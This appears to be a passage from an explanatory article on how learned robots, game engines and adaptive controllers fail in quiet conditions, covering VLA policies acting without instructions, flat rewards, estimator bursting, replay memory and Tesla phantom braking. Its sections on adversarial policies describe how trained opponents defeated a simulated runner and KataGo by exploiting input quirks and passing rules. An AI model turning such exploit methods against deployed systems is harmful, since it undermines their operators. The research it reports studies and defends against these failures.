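*OpenVLA* (2024) gives a clear example. OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The original version of BridgeData V2, one of its training datasets, contained many no-ops, recorded as all-zero actions, and every demonstration began with one. A policy trained on this version often output zeros and froze.

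The OpenVLA team removed the no-ops and retrained the model. It couldn't retrain RT-2-X, a proprietary model used for comparison, whose most likely action was often all zeros. The team used RT-2-X's second most likely action instead, which greatly improved its performance, but still considered retraining the better solution.

Robots can also freeze outside quiet conditions, during the most demanding parts of a task. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports that idling accounted for 84.9% of the failures of a policy trained on unfiltered demonstrations. The robot tended to get stuck near points that required precision, where it repeated very small movements. It learned this from the demonstrations, which also contained small movements at those points.

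Many teams now filter motionless data out of their training sets. *Physical Words* (2026) discards recordings with frozen motion or too many stationary steps. *Practice Makes Policies* (2026) drops every frame in which no joint moves by at least 0.001 from one frame to the next. When the robot is running, it also treats eight nearly motionless steps in a row as the end of the task, so a robot that paused to wait for something could be judged to have finished.

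Keeping the pauses in demonstrations may teach the policy to freeze, but removing them leaves it with no examples of waiting. A filter based only on joint movement can't distinguish hesitation from a deliberate wait, such as holding a cup under a running tap.

Other shortcuts appear when engineers correct a robot's mistakes. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) leave the original policy unchanged and train a small module to correct its actions, using moments when a human operator took over. The module learns to predict the operator's action minus the policy's. If it sees the policy's action, it can cancel that action exactly, and then has to learn the whole task from a few examples. The team therefore hides the action from the module. With two hours of human data, success at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10.0% to 53.3%. Guo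 and colleagues note that each known shortcut has needed its own fix, and call this family of shortcuts "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

### Robots that cannot hold still

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested what happens when a robot has no instruction. They placed six vision-language-action models in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks and gave them an empty instruction. Each model had 200 runs, and none held still in any of them. Five models completed a task that nobody had requested in 30.5 to 94.0% of runs. The sixth rarely completed anything, but the first thing its gripper touched was the stove in 198 of the 200 runs. (Legged robots told to stand can have trouble too, for reasons that involve rewards.)

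Jang and colleagues attribute this to training data in which every demonstration is paired with a task and none shows the robot holding still, partly because some teams remove no-ops. They didn't compare models trained with and without no-ops, so the effect of removing them remains unclear. Keeping them might not have helped, since they occur during tasks and don't show what to do when there is no task.

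Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction didn't stop any of the models, and three of them completed more unrequested tasks. A more successful safeguard compared the model's planned movements under the given instruction with those under an empty one, and held the arm still if they were nearly the same. With five of the six models, it stopped at least 96% of runs that had empty or meaningless instructions and wrongly blocked at most 5% of real tasks. With the sixth, π0.5, it wrongly blocked 22% of real tasks.

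The team also retrained one model, GR00T N1.7, to hold still. In 15% of training examples, they replaced the instruction with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters, and made holding still the correct response. They repeated the retraining for a total of three runs, each with a different random seed. In 1,800 trials with empty or meaningless instructions, the retrained models never completed a task, while a model trained without the replacements completed one in 60.5 to 63.0% of trials. Performance on real tasks hardly changed.

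The arms still drifted, though one version stayed within five centimetres of its starting point in 87.5 to 100% of runs, depending on the instruction, while another did so in only 1 to 57%. The policies had learned to hold still when an instruction didn't look like a task, but not when the task was impossible. When an instruction named an object that wasn't in the kitchen, all three versions started moving in every run and completed some other task in 66 to 70% of runs.

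## Reinforcement learning when every action scores about the same

A policy that learns by imitation has a recorded action to copy at every moment, even on an empty pavement. Reinforcement learning provides only a reward, and a delivery robot on that pavement may get the same reward whether it keeps left, keeps right or weaves. Small errors or leftover habits then determine what it does.

### Value and advantage

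The value of a situation s, written V(s), is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a and then follows its policy. The advantage of the action is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Many training methods make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. These methods include PPO, which most of the robots in this section were trained with.

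If the robot earns 1 point for reaching the customer and nothing for anything else, then on an empty pavement Q is 1 both for keeping left and for keeping right, V is 1, and both advantages are 0. The robot has to estimate these numbers, so individual updates still push its policy slightly in a random direction.

The effect is easier to see in a robot that always takes the action with the highest estimated value. If its network estimates 0.9990 for left and 0.9993 for right, it goes right. A moment later, a slight change in the camera image shifts the estimates to 0.9994 and 0.9991, and it goes left. Errors this small would hardly matter at a busy crossing, where one action is clearly better, but they make the robot weave when both actions are about equally good.

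A robot might also weave because it never trained on empty pavements. To find the cause, its makers could change the reward and the training situations separately. If adding a small penalty for steering stops the weaving, the objective was flat. If training on more empty pavements stops it, the cause was unfamiliar input.

### Discounting

Developers often break such ties by discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ for every step it takes to arrive. Without discounting, a win in 5 moves and a win in 50 both score 1. With γ = 0.99 they score

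0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951 and 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605.

If a policy chose between the quick win and the slow one at random, the value would be 0.778. The quick win would have an advantage of 0.173 and the slow one −0.173.

The difference is much smaller from one move to the next. A player who can win in 5 moves but wastes one will win in 6, which scores 0.941. An estimation error of 0.01 is enough to hide that loss, and the player may waste the next move for the same reason.

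Discounting also changes which risks are worth taking. If only wins score, a certain win in 50 moves is worth 0.605, while a 70% chance of winning in 5 is worth 0.7 × 0.951 = 0.666, so a discounting player would take the gamble. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for board games, and the programs modelled on it learn from the final result without discounting, so quick and slow wins still score the same.

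### Won endgames in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a volunteer project that reproduces AlphaZero for chess. Its network learns from self-play to predict results and suggest moves, and a search uses these predictions to choose a move. Users noticed that in won endgames it often shuffled its pieces instead of finishing the game. In the April 2020 discussion *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?*, one contributor wrote that the endgame results were already quite good and the games "just ugly". In the forum thread *Lc0 ... the GOOD and the BAD*, one poster blamed the search for giving every winning line the same value and proposed a tiny bonus for shorter ones.

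The project adopted a similar idea in May 2020. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced a "moves left head", an extra network output that predicts how much longer the game will last. If two moves both look certain to win, but the network predicts 10 more moves after one and 60 after the other, the search can now add a small bonus to the first. The developers also planned to use the prediction when generating training games, so that the network itself would learn moves that make progress. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Releases*, version 0.30.0 later raised the default threshold for the bonus from 0 to 0.8 and made the bonus take effect gradually, which largely confines it to positions that are nearly decided.

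The announcement expressed only a hope for less shuffling and gave no measurements. A later forum comment in *Lc0 Game Length* says that the new output didn't seem to make Leela stronger but did reduce the "trolling" it was known for in endgames. If that is right, the objective had been flat, because the new output changed how Leela won with little effect on how often it won.

Leela also seems able to pick moves that keep a win. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) compared Leela's moves with tablebases, which contain perfect play for every position with few pieces. It tested all non-trivial endgames with three or four pieces and counted a mistake only when a move turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. With 400 search steps per move, a strong network made no mistakes with three pieces. With four pieces, it made between 0 and 423 mistakes in each type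 of endgame, out of 1.6 to 5.5 million positions.

However, Haque and colleagues didn't check whether each move brought checkmate closer. A player can keep a winning position on every move without ever delivering checkmate, until the fifty-move rule allows a draw. They left open how often this would happen. They also used a version that already had the moves-left output, so the results don't show how earlier versions would have performed.

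In *Policy determining quiet early opening preferences of Leela*, a forum user reported in October 2020 that Leela often reached won endgames against an older program and then drew them under the fifty-move rule. But the user said most of these games came down to king and rook against king and rook. That endgame is usually a draw with correct play, so Leela may not have been winning some of these games.

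### KataGo's score term

Go offers a natural tie-break, because a player can win by one point or by fifty. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes how KataGo, a strong open-source program, uses the score. A win counts 1 and a loss −1, and the program adds

u = c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b),

where x is the final lead in points and b is the width of the board. The weight c was 0.5 at first and 0.4 after two days of training. At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the lead it currently expects.

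Suppose KataGo expects to win by 30 points on a board 19 lines wide, and one move would gain two more. The win counts 1 either way. With x₀ = 30 and c = 0.4, the two points add about 0.027. If x₀ had stayed at 0, they would add only about 0.007, because the arctan curve flattens out far from its centre. (This treats the scores as certain, while KataGo averages over a range of predictions.)

The bonus can also lead KataGo to choose a move that is less likely to win. A drop of one percentage point in the chance of winning lowers the expected result by 0.02, so KataGo would choose a move with that drop to gain those two points.

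The term's main purpose was to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap play, but according to the paper it also gives a good learning signal in games already won or lost. KataGo still learns less from these games, because once the losing side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5% for five turns, it searches less and keeps fewer positions for training. As that chance approaches zero, it keeps only a tenth of them. AlphaZero would have resigned at that point and had no later positions to train on. A program may therefore play decided games badly both because little is at stake and because it has trained on few of them.

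### Robots told to stand

Engineers often train walking robots on random speed commands. Suppose a program draws the forward speed from −0.5 to 2.0 metres per second, the sideways speed from −0.5 to 0.5, and the turning speed from −0.5 to 0.5 radians per second. It will almost never draw exactly zero for all three. Even the chance that all three fall within 0.01 of zero is about 1 in 300,000.

In *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) point out that many learned walking controllers have no standing mode and walk in place instead. To avoid this in Digit, a two-legged robot, they drew each new command from five equally likely categories, one of which was standing, so the robot practised standing for about a fifth of its commands.

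More training alone doesn't help when the reward barely distinguishes between actions. If a robot told to stand still is rewarded only for matching the commanded speed, stepping on the spot scores almost as well as standing. van Marum and colleagues ignored foot contact during standing, because rewarding the robot for keeping both feet on the ground would also penalise the steps it needs to take after a push. They relied instead on small rewards for low effort, a steady body and actions that change little, most of which favour standing still.

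They also changed the shape of the speed reward. If e is the speed error in metres per second, the reward is proportional to exp(−5e²) during walking and exp(−5|e|) during standing. A slow drift of 0.05 metres per second reduces this reward by about 1% under the walking formula but 22% under the standing one.

*Learning Bipedal Walking On Planned Footsteps For Humanoid Robots* (2022) rewards stillness directly. During walking, its reward penalises foot movement whenever both feet should be on the ground. When the robot receives step targets of zero, both feet should be on the ground for the whole walking cycle, so the penalty always applies. Van Marum and colleagues object that rewarding slow feet during standing makes it harder for a robot to recover from pushes.

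The researchers tested recovery by using a falling weight to pull the standing robot with forces of 79 to 214 newtons for 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. With the first controller, the robot fell under the hardest backward pull, and it sometimes withstood a stronger sideways pull but fell under a weaker one. That controller had been trained only with very short pushes. After it was retrained with longer ones, the robot stayed standing in every test, including pulls of 258 newtons.

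The team didn't measure stepping, jitter or energy use during standing, so these results don't show how still the robot stood, or whether the extra practice or the new rewards helped more. The training pushes may also have made the robot restless. In the first controller's training, every 20-millisecond frame had a 1% chance of a push, or one push every two seconds on average. Only about 5% of six-second stands would pass without a push. The team noticed that its controllers stomped when they walked and used more energy than the manufacturer's, and suspects they were always preparing for a disturbance.

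### Smoothing the actions

Learned controllers can also jitter when the objective isn't flat. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) built a simple task in which an agent sees its distance from a goal and chooses how far to move, so the best action is to move exactly that distance. Their agents instead learned to push almost fully one way or the other, which made them oscillate around the goal. The team suspects that the agents picked up this habit early in training and couldn't unlearn it.

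Their remedy, called CAPS, subtracts two penalties from the usual training objective J:

J − λ_T ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖ − λ_S ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄)‖.

Here π(s) is the action in situation s, and s̄ is the current situation with a little random noise added. The first penalty discourages changes in action from one moment to the next. The second discourages different actions in nearly identical situations, which would stop the delivery robot from weaving in response to tiny changes in its camera image. The weights λ_T and λ_S set the strengths of the two penalties.

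Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS on a real four-rotor drone. The roughness score in the table is higher when the motor signals contain more rapid oscillation.

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Roughness (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (PID) | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.30 |
| First penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
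| Second penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS, both penalties | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS cut the current by almost 80% and the roughness by 96% compared with Neuroflight, but it followed the pilot's commands less accurately, a loss the team considered acceptable. The penalties may not explain the whole difference, because the team also simplified the rewards. In addition, it compared the average of ten CAPS controllers with the single best Neuroflight controller.

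A later paper, *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), says that the first penalty affected smoothness more in the CAPS experiments. In the drone flights, however, the second penalty alone gave the smoother signal but greatly reduced accuracy. No test involved a standing robot, where a penalty on changing actions might help most because little else separates one action from another.

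Filtering the controller's output can worsen control, although it seems simpler. Mysore and colleagues added filters to a well-trained network that was tracking a constant goal. Two filters caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third made the network lose control completely, probably because it had never learned to allow for the filter.

### Opponents that lie on the ground

An opponent who does nothing useful can also make a game look easy. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied a game in which a simulated humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. They took a runner that had already trained against earlier versions of its opponent, kept its policy fixed, and trained a new blocker against it, rewarding the blocker only for winning.

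The new blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. The team then hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a typical starting position. The table shows how often the blocker won.

| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Blocker hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
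| Trained to beat this runner | 86% | 1% |

The runner wins by crossing the line and loses by falling, so the objective isn't flat here. The sight of the blocker caused the failure. Gleave and colleagues also found that the activity inside the runner's network was very different with this blocker than with a normal opponent, which suggests the input was unfamiliar.

The trained blocker won by finding particular poses that upset this runner, not through inactivity alone. A lifeless blocker that exerted no force won less than 1% of games. So did one that moved at random, even though it made the runner's network activity nearly as unusual as the trained blocker did. In a penalty shoot-out, lifeless and random opponents won 30 to 50% of games, but a goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker misses, so this is weak evidence that stillness confused the kicker.

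Further training protected the runner only against the blocker it had trained on, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. A runner trained against that blocker alone could no longer play well against normal blockers, while one trained against both kinds lost to the normal blocker in 57% of games, up from 48%. New blockers trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the first had originally. They also lay on the ground, but they won by physically tripping the runner.

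### Passing too early at Go

A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that exploited this rule against KataGo. (This is not the Wang of the Whisper or driving studies.) The opponent secured one corner and scattered weak stones across the rest of the board. KataGo could easily have captured most of these stones, and it predicted that it would win. But it passed before capturing them, and the opponent then passed too. KataGo lost because the computer rules in use gave it no points for territory that still contained enemy stones.

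The opponent won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo searched 8 positions per move, an opponent that simulated this search exactly won 88%, while one that used an approximation requiring less computation won 15%. According to the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, 8 positions per move is about the most search the attack can beat. A search that looks at both passes reaches the end of the game and can detect that KataGo has lost.

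Human players usually agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting, and by that standard KataGo was winning. Some people suggested that KataGo passed because it was following this human convention. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off its features for human-style play and that it had trained on the rules used in these games at least as often as on any others.

Passing lost KataGo the game, while capturing the stones would have won it. In training, however, the two actions may often have scored the same. The rules automatically remove enemy stones from territory that is completely secure, so once everything is secure, passing and capturing lead to the same score. KataGo may have learned to pass in such positions and then done the same in unfamiliar ones that only looked secure. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. A simple hard-coded strategy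 also won almost half of its games as white against the same network, so the failure didn't depend entirely on a specially trained opponent.

Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves were inside its own secure territory. The early-pass attack lost all 1,000 games against this version, which otherwise played about as well as before. But when they trained a new opponent against it, that opponent exploited a different weakness. KataGo would build a large ring of stones and fail to detect that the ring was about to be captured. The table includes later results from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024).

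| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attack | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Early pass | 99.9% |
| Ban on early passing | 0 | Early pass | 0% |
| Ban on early passing | 4,096 | Ring | 95.7% |
| Training on ring positions | 65,536 | New ring | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | New ring | 81% |

Tseng and colleagues also used a different type of network, and ring attacks beat that version too. These attacks work in complicated positions with many stones at stake, so they show how hard it is to defend a Go program in general but provide little evidence about how it behaves in quiet conditions.

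KataGo's developers later changed how its search handles passing. According to the release notes, *Various bugfixes for search and training*, the search now better distinguishes rules that require players to capture dead stones from rules that don't. The developers intended the change to address a different, rare problem with passing, and the notes include no win rates.

The ban on early passing also created a new fault. In a position called a seki, the two sides share empty points that neither should fill, because whoever plays there first loses stones. Wang and colleagues show a game that KataGo, playing black, would have won by 8.5 points by passing. The version with the ban had to play, and it lost by 25.5 points after filling one of the shared empty points.

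## Systems that keep learning while nothing happens

The policies described so far had finished learning before researchers tested them. Some machines keep adjusting their parameters while they work, for example to allow for worn tyres or a heavier load. A calm period can damage such a system, with no visible sign until activity returns.

### Recursive least squares

A delivery robot's controller needs to know how much speed each volt at the motors will produce. The figure depends on the load and the state of the tyres, so the robot might estimate it continuously. Let φₖ be the voltage at step k, yₖ the measured speed and θ the speed per volt. Recursive least squares, a standard method, looks for the θ that minimises

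Σ λᵏ⁻ⁱ (yᵢ − φᵢθ)²,

plus a term for the initial guess, which fades in the same way. The forgetting factor λ makes old readings count for less. With λ = 0.99, a reading from 100 steps ago has about 37% of the weight of a new one. Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, put suitable values between 0.99 and 0.9999, and say that engineers typically find them by trial and error.

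The robot doesn't have to redo the sum at every step. It keeps its current estimate θₖ and an uncertainty Pₖ, and updates both:

Pₖ₊₁ = Pₖ / (λ + Pₖφₖ²)

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + Pₖ₊₁ φₖ (yₖ − φₖθₖ).

The last bracket is the prediction error, and P controls how far the estimate moves in response. If the robot drives at a steady 1 volt, P settles at 1 − λ = 0.01, so each reading corrects 1% of the error.

When the robot is parked, φ is 0. The estimate doesn't change, but P is divided by 0.99 at every step. After 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds at ten readings a second, P has grown by a factor of 0.99⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 23,000, from 0.01 to about 232. *SIFt-RLS* (2024) calls this growth covariance windup. With several parameters, P is a matrix, and it grows in every direction that the inputs carry no information about.

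The trouble starts with the first reading after the wait. Suppose the estimate is exactly right, at 1 metre per second per volt, when the robot begins to creep forward at 0.05 volts and its speed sensor reads 0.1 metres per second too low. This reading lowers the estimate by 0.74, to 0.26, whereas a reading like it during normal driving would lower the estimate by about 0.00005.

A forgetting factor of 0.999 only delays this, as P then takes about 10,000 steps to grow as much. A factor of 1 prevents the growth, but P then shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. Hovd and Bitmead, in *Directional Leakage and Parameter Drift*, point out that the estimator then effectively stops updating and can't follow even slow changes.

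### Persistent excitation

To avoid windup, the inputs have to keep supplying information. They are persistently exciting if there are a window length N and positive numbers α and β such that, for every starting step j,

αI ≤ Σ φᵢᵀφᵢ ≤ βI,

where the sum runs from i = j to j + N, φᵢ is now a row of inputs and I is the identity matrix. In other words, every window must contain at least a fixed amount of information about each parameter and each combination of parameters.

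Steady driving on an empty pavement can fail this test even though the robot is moving. Suppose the robot estimates its speed per volt and a constant speed loss from friction. At a steady 1.5 volts, it travels at 1.2 metres per second. A speed of 1.0 per volt with a loss of 0.3 fits this exactly, and so does 2.0 per volt with a loss of 1.8. Only a change in voltage can distinguish them. Goel and colleagues note that a single sine wave as input can identify two parameters, while white noise can identify any number.

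Hovd and Bitmead simulated a similar case with two unknown parameters, a constant input and noisy measurements. The parameter estimates quickly reached values that gave the correct steady output, then wandered along the line of all such values. An engineer who watched only the prediction error would have seen little sign of a problem.

### Bursting

When the parked robot's estimate is 0.26 and it has to reach 1.2 metres per second, its controller divides 1.2 by 0.26 and sends 4.6 volts. If the motors respond at once, the robot lunges forward at 4.6 metres per second. This reading is very informative, so the next update brings the estimate back to 1.00.

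Control engineers call such episodes bursting. *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (Anderson, 1985) showed that several widely used estimation methods can produce bursts that die down. Hovd and Bitmead describe the usual cycle, in which the estimates drift harmlessly until they approach values at which the modeled machine is almost uncontrollable. The controller then makes violent moves, which supply informative data and return the estimates to reasonable values, and the drift begins again.

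Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, gives an example that needs no noise. The output y of a simulated process follows

y(t+1) = 1.5 y(t) + a + u(t),

where u is the controller's action. The controller has to hold y at 1. It estimates the coefficient 1.5 but doesn't know about the constant offset a. With a = 0.9, the output settles at 1 only when the estimate reaches 2.4, so the controller meets its target by getting the parameter badly wrong. With Åström's settings, this balance becomes unstable once a exceeds about 0.95, and his simulations of the unstable case burst repeatedly.

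Newer estimators can burst too. Moving horizon estimation (MHE) fits a model to a recent window of data. In a simulation in *MHE under parametric uncertainty* (2023), the parameter estimate drifted while the input was tiny compared with the noise, and errors appeared whenever the input returned to 1.

Most of this evidence is proofs and simulations. Åström does list an engineering paper on bursting in adaptive hybrids, circuits that suppress echo on telephone lines, but none of these works measures how often bursts happen in real equipment.

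### Remedies and their costs

A dead zone stops the updates while the prediction error is small, so noise can't shift the estimate, but it can also leave the estimate less accurate. If the robot ignores errors below 0.1 metres per second, then at 1 volt its estimate can stay wrong by up to 0.1.

Dead zones also fail when the machine changes during the calm. Suppose someone loads a heavy order into the parked robot, and its true speed per volt falls from 1.2 to 0.8. At zero volts every estimate predicts zero speed, so there is no error to learn from. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, describes the estimator as "blind" to such changes. When the robot next applies 2 volts, its prediction will be wrong by 0.8 metres per second, which is 2 volts times the 0.4 drop in speed per volt. Tsakalis proves that for a broad class of estimators the worst error is at least the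 largest input times the width of the range of possible parameters, though a dead zone alters the exact bound. Slower changes can cause the same error if the calm lasts longer.

Leakage constantly pulls the estimate towards a reference value. This counters the build-up described in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), where a disturbance can drive a parameter towards infinity because the controller keeps adding up errors. Leakage also pulls the estimate away from the truth during normal driving, unless the reference value is correct. Hovd and Bitmead therefore apply it only in directions about which the data provide no information. This stopped the drift in their simulations, although they warn that a poor initial guess can still cause an early burst.

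Another option is to pause forgetting. Goel and colleagues discount old data only in directions where the new information exceeds a threshold. The parked robot's P would then stay at 0.01, so one bad reading could do little harm. But if the robot's load had changed during the wait, it would correct only 1% of the error per reading and need about 70 readings to halve it. With the inflated P, it would have adapted almost at once if its next reading was good.

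Anderson's remedy was to add input signals that contain many frequencies, which for a parked robot means rolling back and forth. *Exponential parameter and tracking error convergence guarantees* calls forcing excitation in this way resource-intensive and often infeasible, and instead combines new data with selected recordings from more active periods.

### Replay memories

Deep reinforcement learning reuses recorded data on a larger scale. A replay memory stores experiences, each consisting of a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation, and the network trains on random samples of them. When the memory is full, new experiences usually overwrite the oldest. If the delivery robot stored ten experiences a second, a memory of one million would cover about 28 hours of driving, so after a few days on empty pavements it would contain no examples of crowds.

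de Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2015), in *The importance of experience replay database composition in deep reinforcement learning*, studied a robot control task in simulation and on real equipment. They found that training can fail when the stored experiences cover too few situations and actions. They also stressed the value of bad experiences, far from anything a good policy would do. A competent policy rarely produces these, so it gradually loses its examples of how to recover from mistakes.

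The same group examined the problem more closely in *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control* (de Bruin, Kober and colleagues, 2018). A simulated motor had to swing a pendulum upright and balance it. The motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so it had to gain momentum by first swinging the pendulum the other way. The memory held the last 50 attempts, and over the first 500 attempts the team reduced the random exploration to a tenth of its original strength.

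In one illustrated run, the policy could swing the pendulum up in either direction after 100 attempts, but it favoured one. The memory gradually filled with swings in that direction, and by attempt 390 the policy was unable to swing the pendulum up the other way. The preferred direction then switched several times in quick succession, and by attempt 507 the policy could no longer balance the pendulum at all.

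To test whether lack of variety was the cause, de Bruin and colleagues replaced some stored experiences with artificial ones that started from random situations or used random actions. Learning became much more stable, especially with small memories. This was not a practical remedy, because it needed an exact model of the pendulum. Keeping every experience and replaying those with the largest prediction errors also worked very well.

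On another task, moving a steel ball with magnets, both random situations and keeping all the data made performance worse. The team suggests that because the magnets pull unevenly, the network must be very precise in the places the ball actually visits, and that it may not manage this if it also has to fit old data.

Neither task was quiet in the ordinary sense. The pendulum started every attempt hanging down, so the memory never held only uneventful data. The experiments show that a narrow memory does harm, and a long calm period could produce one.

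### Later work on forgetting

Agents can keep their replay memory varied by choosing which experiences to discard. De Bruin and colleagues (2016), in *Improved deep reinforcement learning for robotics through distribution-based experience retention*, aimed for a mixture of the experiences the current policy produces and an even spread. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) reserved 10% of the memory for experiences from earlier training and never overwrote them. This worked well in its tests, but some popular methods, including PPO, have no replay memory. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) keeps a small memory of recent experiences and a compressed selection of those that drop out of it. In a simulated pinball task, it performed about as well as a memory 50 times larger.

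Old data also have drawbacks. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) found that game-playing agents generally did better with data from more recent policies, although games with rare rewards benefited from older data. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) says that replay helps only to the extent that the past resembles the future.

Language models can lose skills during reinforcement learning for a related reason. In a common method, the model answers each question several times, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If all the answers are correct, every advantage is zero. Although a mastered question remains in the dataset, it therefore stops contributing to training, and later updates can erode the skill.

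*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) collected the successful answers from such training and used them to train fresh copies of the models, once in the original order and once shuffled. It measured forgetting as the drop from the best success rate on each question to the final one. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject, by 1.8 to 8.1 percentage points, and led to a lower final success rate in four. Mixing in earlier successes reduced forgetting in all six. The model's style of answering also changes during training, so the experiment doesn't show how much forgetting comes from mastered questions dropping out.

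*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that language models forget less when they train on their own current answers than on answers saved from the initial model. This result is compatible with that of Shen and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict, because *Retaining by Doing* varied which version of the model wrote the answers, while Shen and colleagues varied only their order.

### Which deployed systems are at risk

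These failures affect systems that keep learning in use, such as adaptive controllers, echo cancellers, filters that estimate parameters as they run, and robots that continue reinforcement learning. A system with frozen weights, such as Whisper, can't fail in these ways because its weights are the same after a silent night as before it. One machine can contain both kinds of component, so a delivery robot with a frozen driving policy may still misjudge its speed per volt after a long wait if a separate component keeps updating that estimate.

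Freezing a system's weights also protects it only until its developers retrain it. If they retrain it mainly on recent logs of mostly quiet periods, they could recreate the replay problem more slowly. A system that writes to its own memory, such as a language-model agent that keeps notes, may fail in a similar way even if its weights stay frozen, because routine entries can crowd out the useful ones.

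## Reports from public roads

Drivers have complained about cars that brake on clear roads, and residents have filmed empty driverless taxis circling a dead-end street. Learned policies going wrong in quiet conditions could explain these cases, but so could the hand-written rules that these cars also follow. With the taxis, the fault could also lie with the dispatch program that chooses their destinations or the staff who help them remotely.

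### Braking on clear roads

In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla cars that braked for no apparent reason. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) lists 354 complaints from the previous nine months about 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars, of which there were about 416,000. The drivers had been using cruise control or other assistance features at highway speeds, and often reported that the car braked several times on one drive.

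NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring anything of Tesla. By then it covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 complaints, most of which had gone to Tesla. According to the closing summary, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), a car typically lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds, and the driver overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. NHTSA found no crashes and judged the demonstrated hazard low, but added that closing the case doesn't mean there is no defect.

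The drivers saw no vehicle ahead in their lane, and many described a fast road in sunshine with shadows across it. But the complaints can't show whether needless braking is more common on clear roads than in traffic, because a driver whose car slows down behind a lorry will assume that the lorry is the reason and won't complain. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024) also defines the alleged defect as braking with no imminent collision hazard.

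Publicity also affected the numbers. NHTSA notes that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla's software updates of February and March 2022 may account for much of this decline, but some owners may have stopped reporting the problem.

A learned component was probably involved. Tesla switched from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, and NHTSA found that some of the complaint and field data were consistent with that change. Software that recognises objects in camera images is generally learned. However, NHTSA doesn't name the component that failed, or say whether Tesla's updates retrained a network or changed a setting. In 2024 it asked Tesla which object, if any, the car had detected in each incident, and requested measurements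 from 148 clips already classed as false slowdowns. The closing summary doesn't include the answers.

### How weak evidence can trigger braking

A car can brake needlessly even when its software works as intended. Suppose the software estimates the probability p that there is an obstacle ahead, and brakes when

p × (cost of a crash) > (1 − p) × (cost of needless braking).

If a crash is 10,000 times as bad as needless braking, the car should brake whenever the odds of an obstacle are better than 1 to 10,000. Suppose the odds on an open road are 1 to 100,000 at any moment. The camera then picks up a dark band across the lane, which is 50 times as likely to appear when there is an obstacle as when the road is clear. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise to 50 to 100,000, or 1 to 2,000. This is above the threshold, so the car brakes, even though there is a real obstacle in only about 1 in 2,000 such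 cases.

A second sensor can prevent this. Suppose a radar detects 95% of obstacles and gives a false alarm on 1% of clear stretches. If it detects nothing, the odds of an obstacle fall by a factor of about 20, to roughly 1 to 40,000, and the car drives on. Without the radar, the car would brake for the shadow. Tesla's switch to cameras could have increased false braking in this way, but NHTSA's documents don't give the threshold Tesla used, so this is only a possible explanation.

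A higher threshold of 1 to 1,000 would also stop the braking, but the car would then ignore any real obstacle that looked no more distinct than the shadow. Developers also have reason to set a lower threshold for slowing down than for an emergency stop, because needless slowing does less harm. NHTSA describes the braking in the complaints as separate from Tesla's automatic emergency brakes, and the cars didn't come to a complete stop.

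More training on clear roads wouldn't help in this example, because the car's probabilities are already correct. Most of its alarms are false because real obstacles are so rare on open roads. Anomaly detectors have the same base-rate problem.

### Empty taxis in Atlanta

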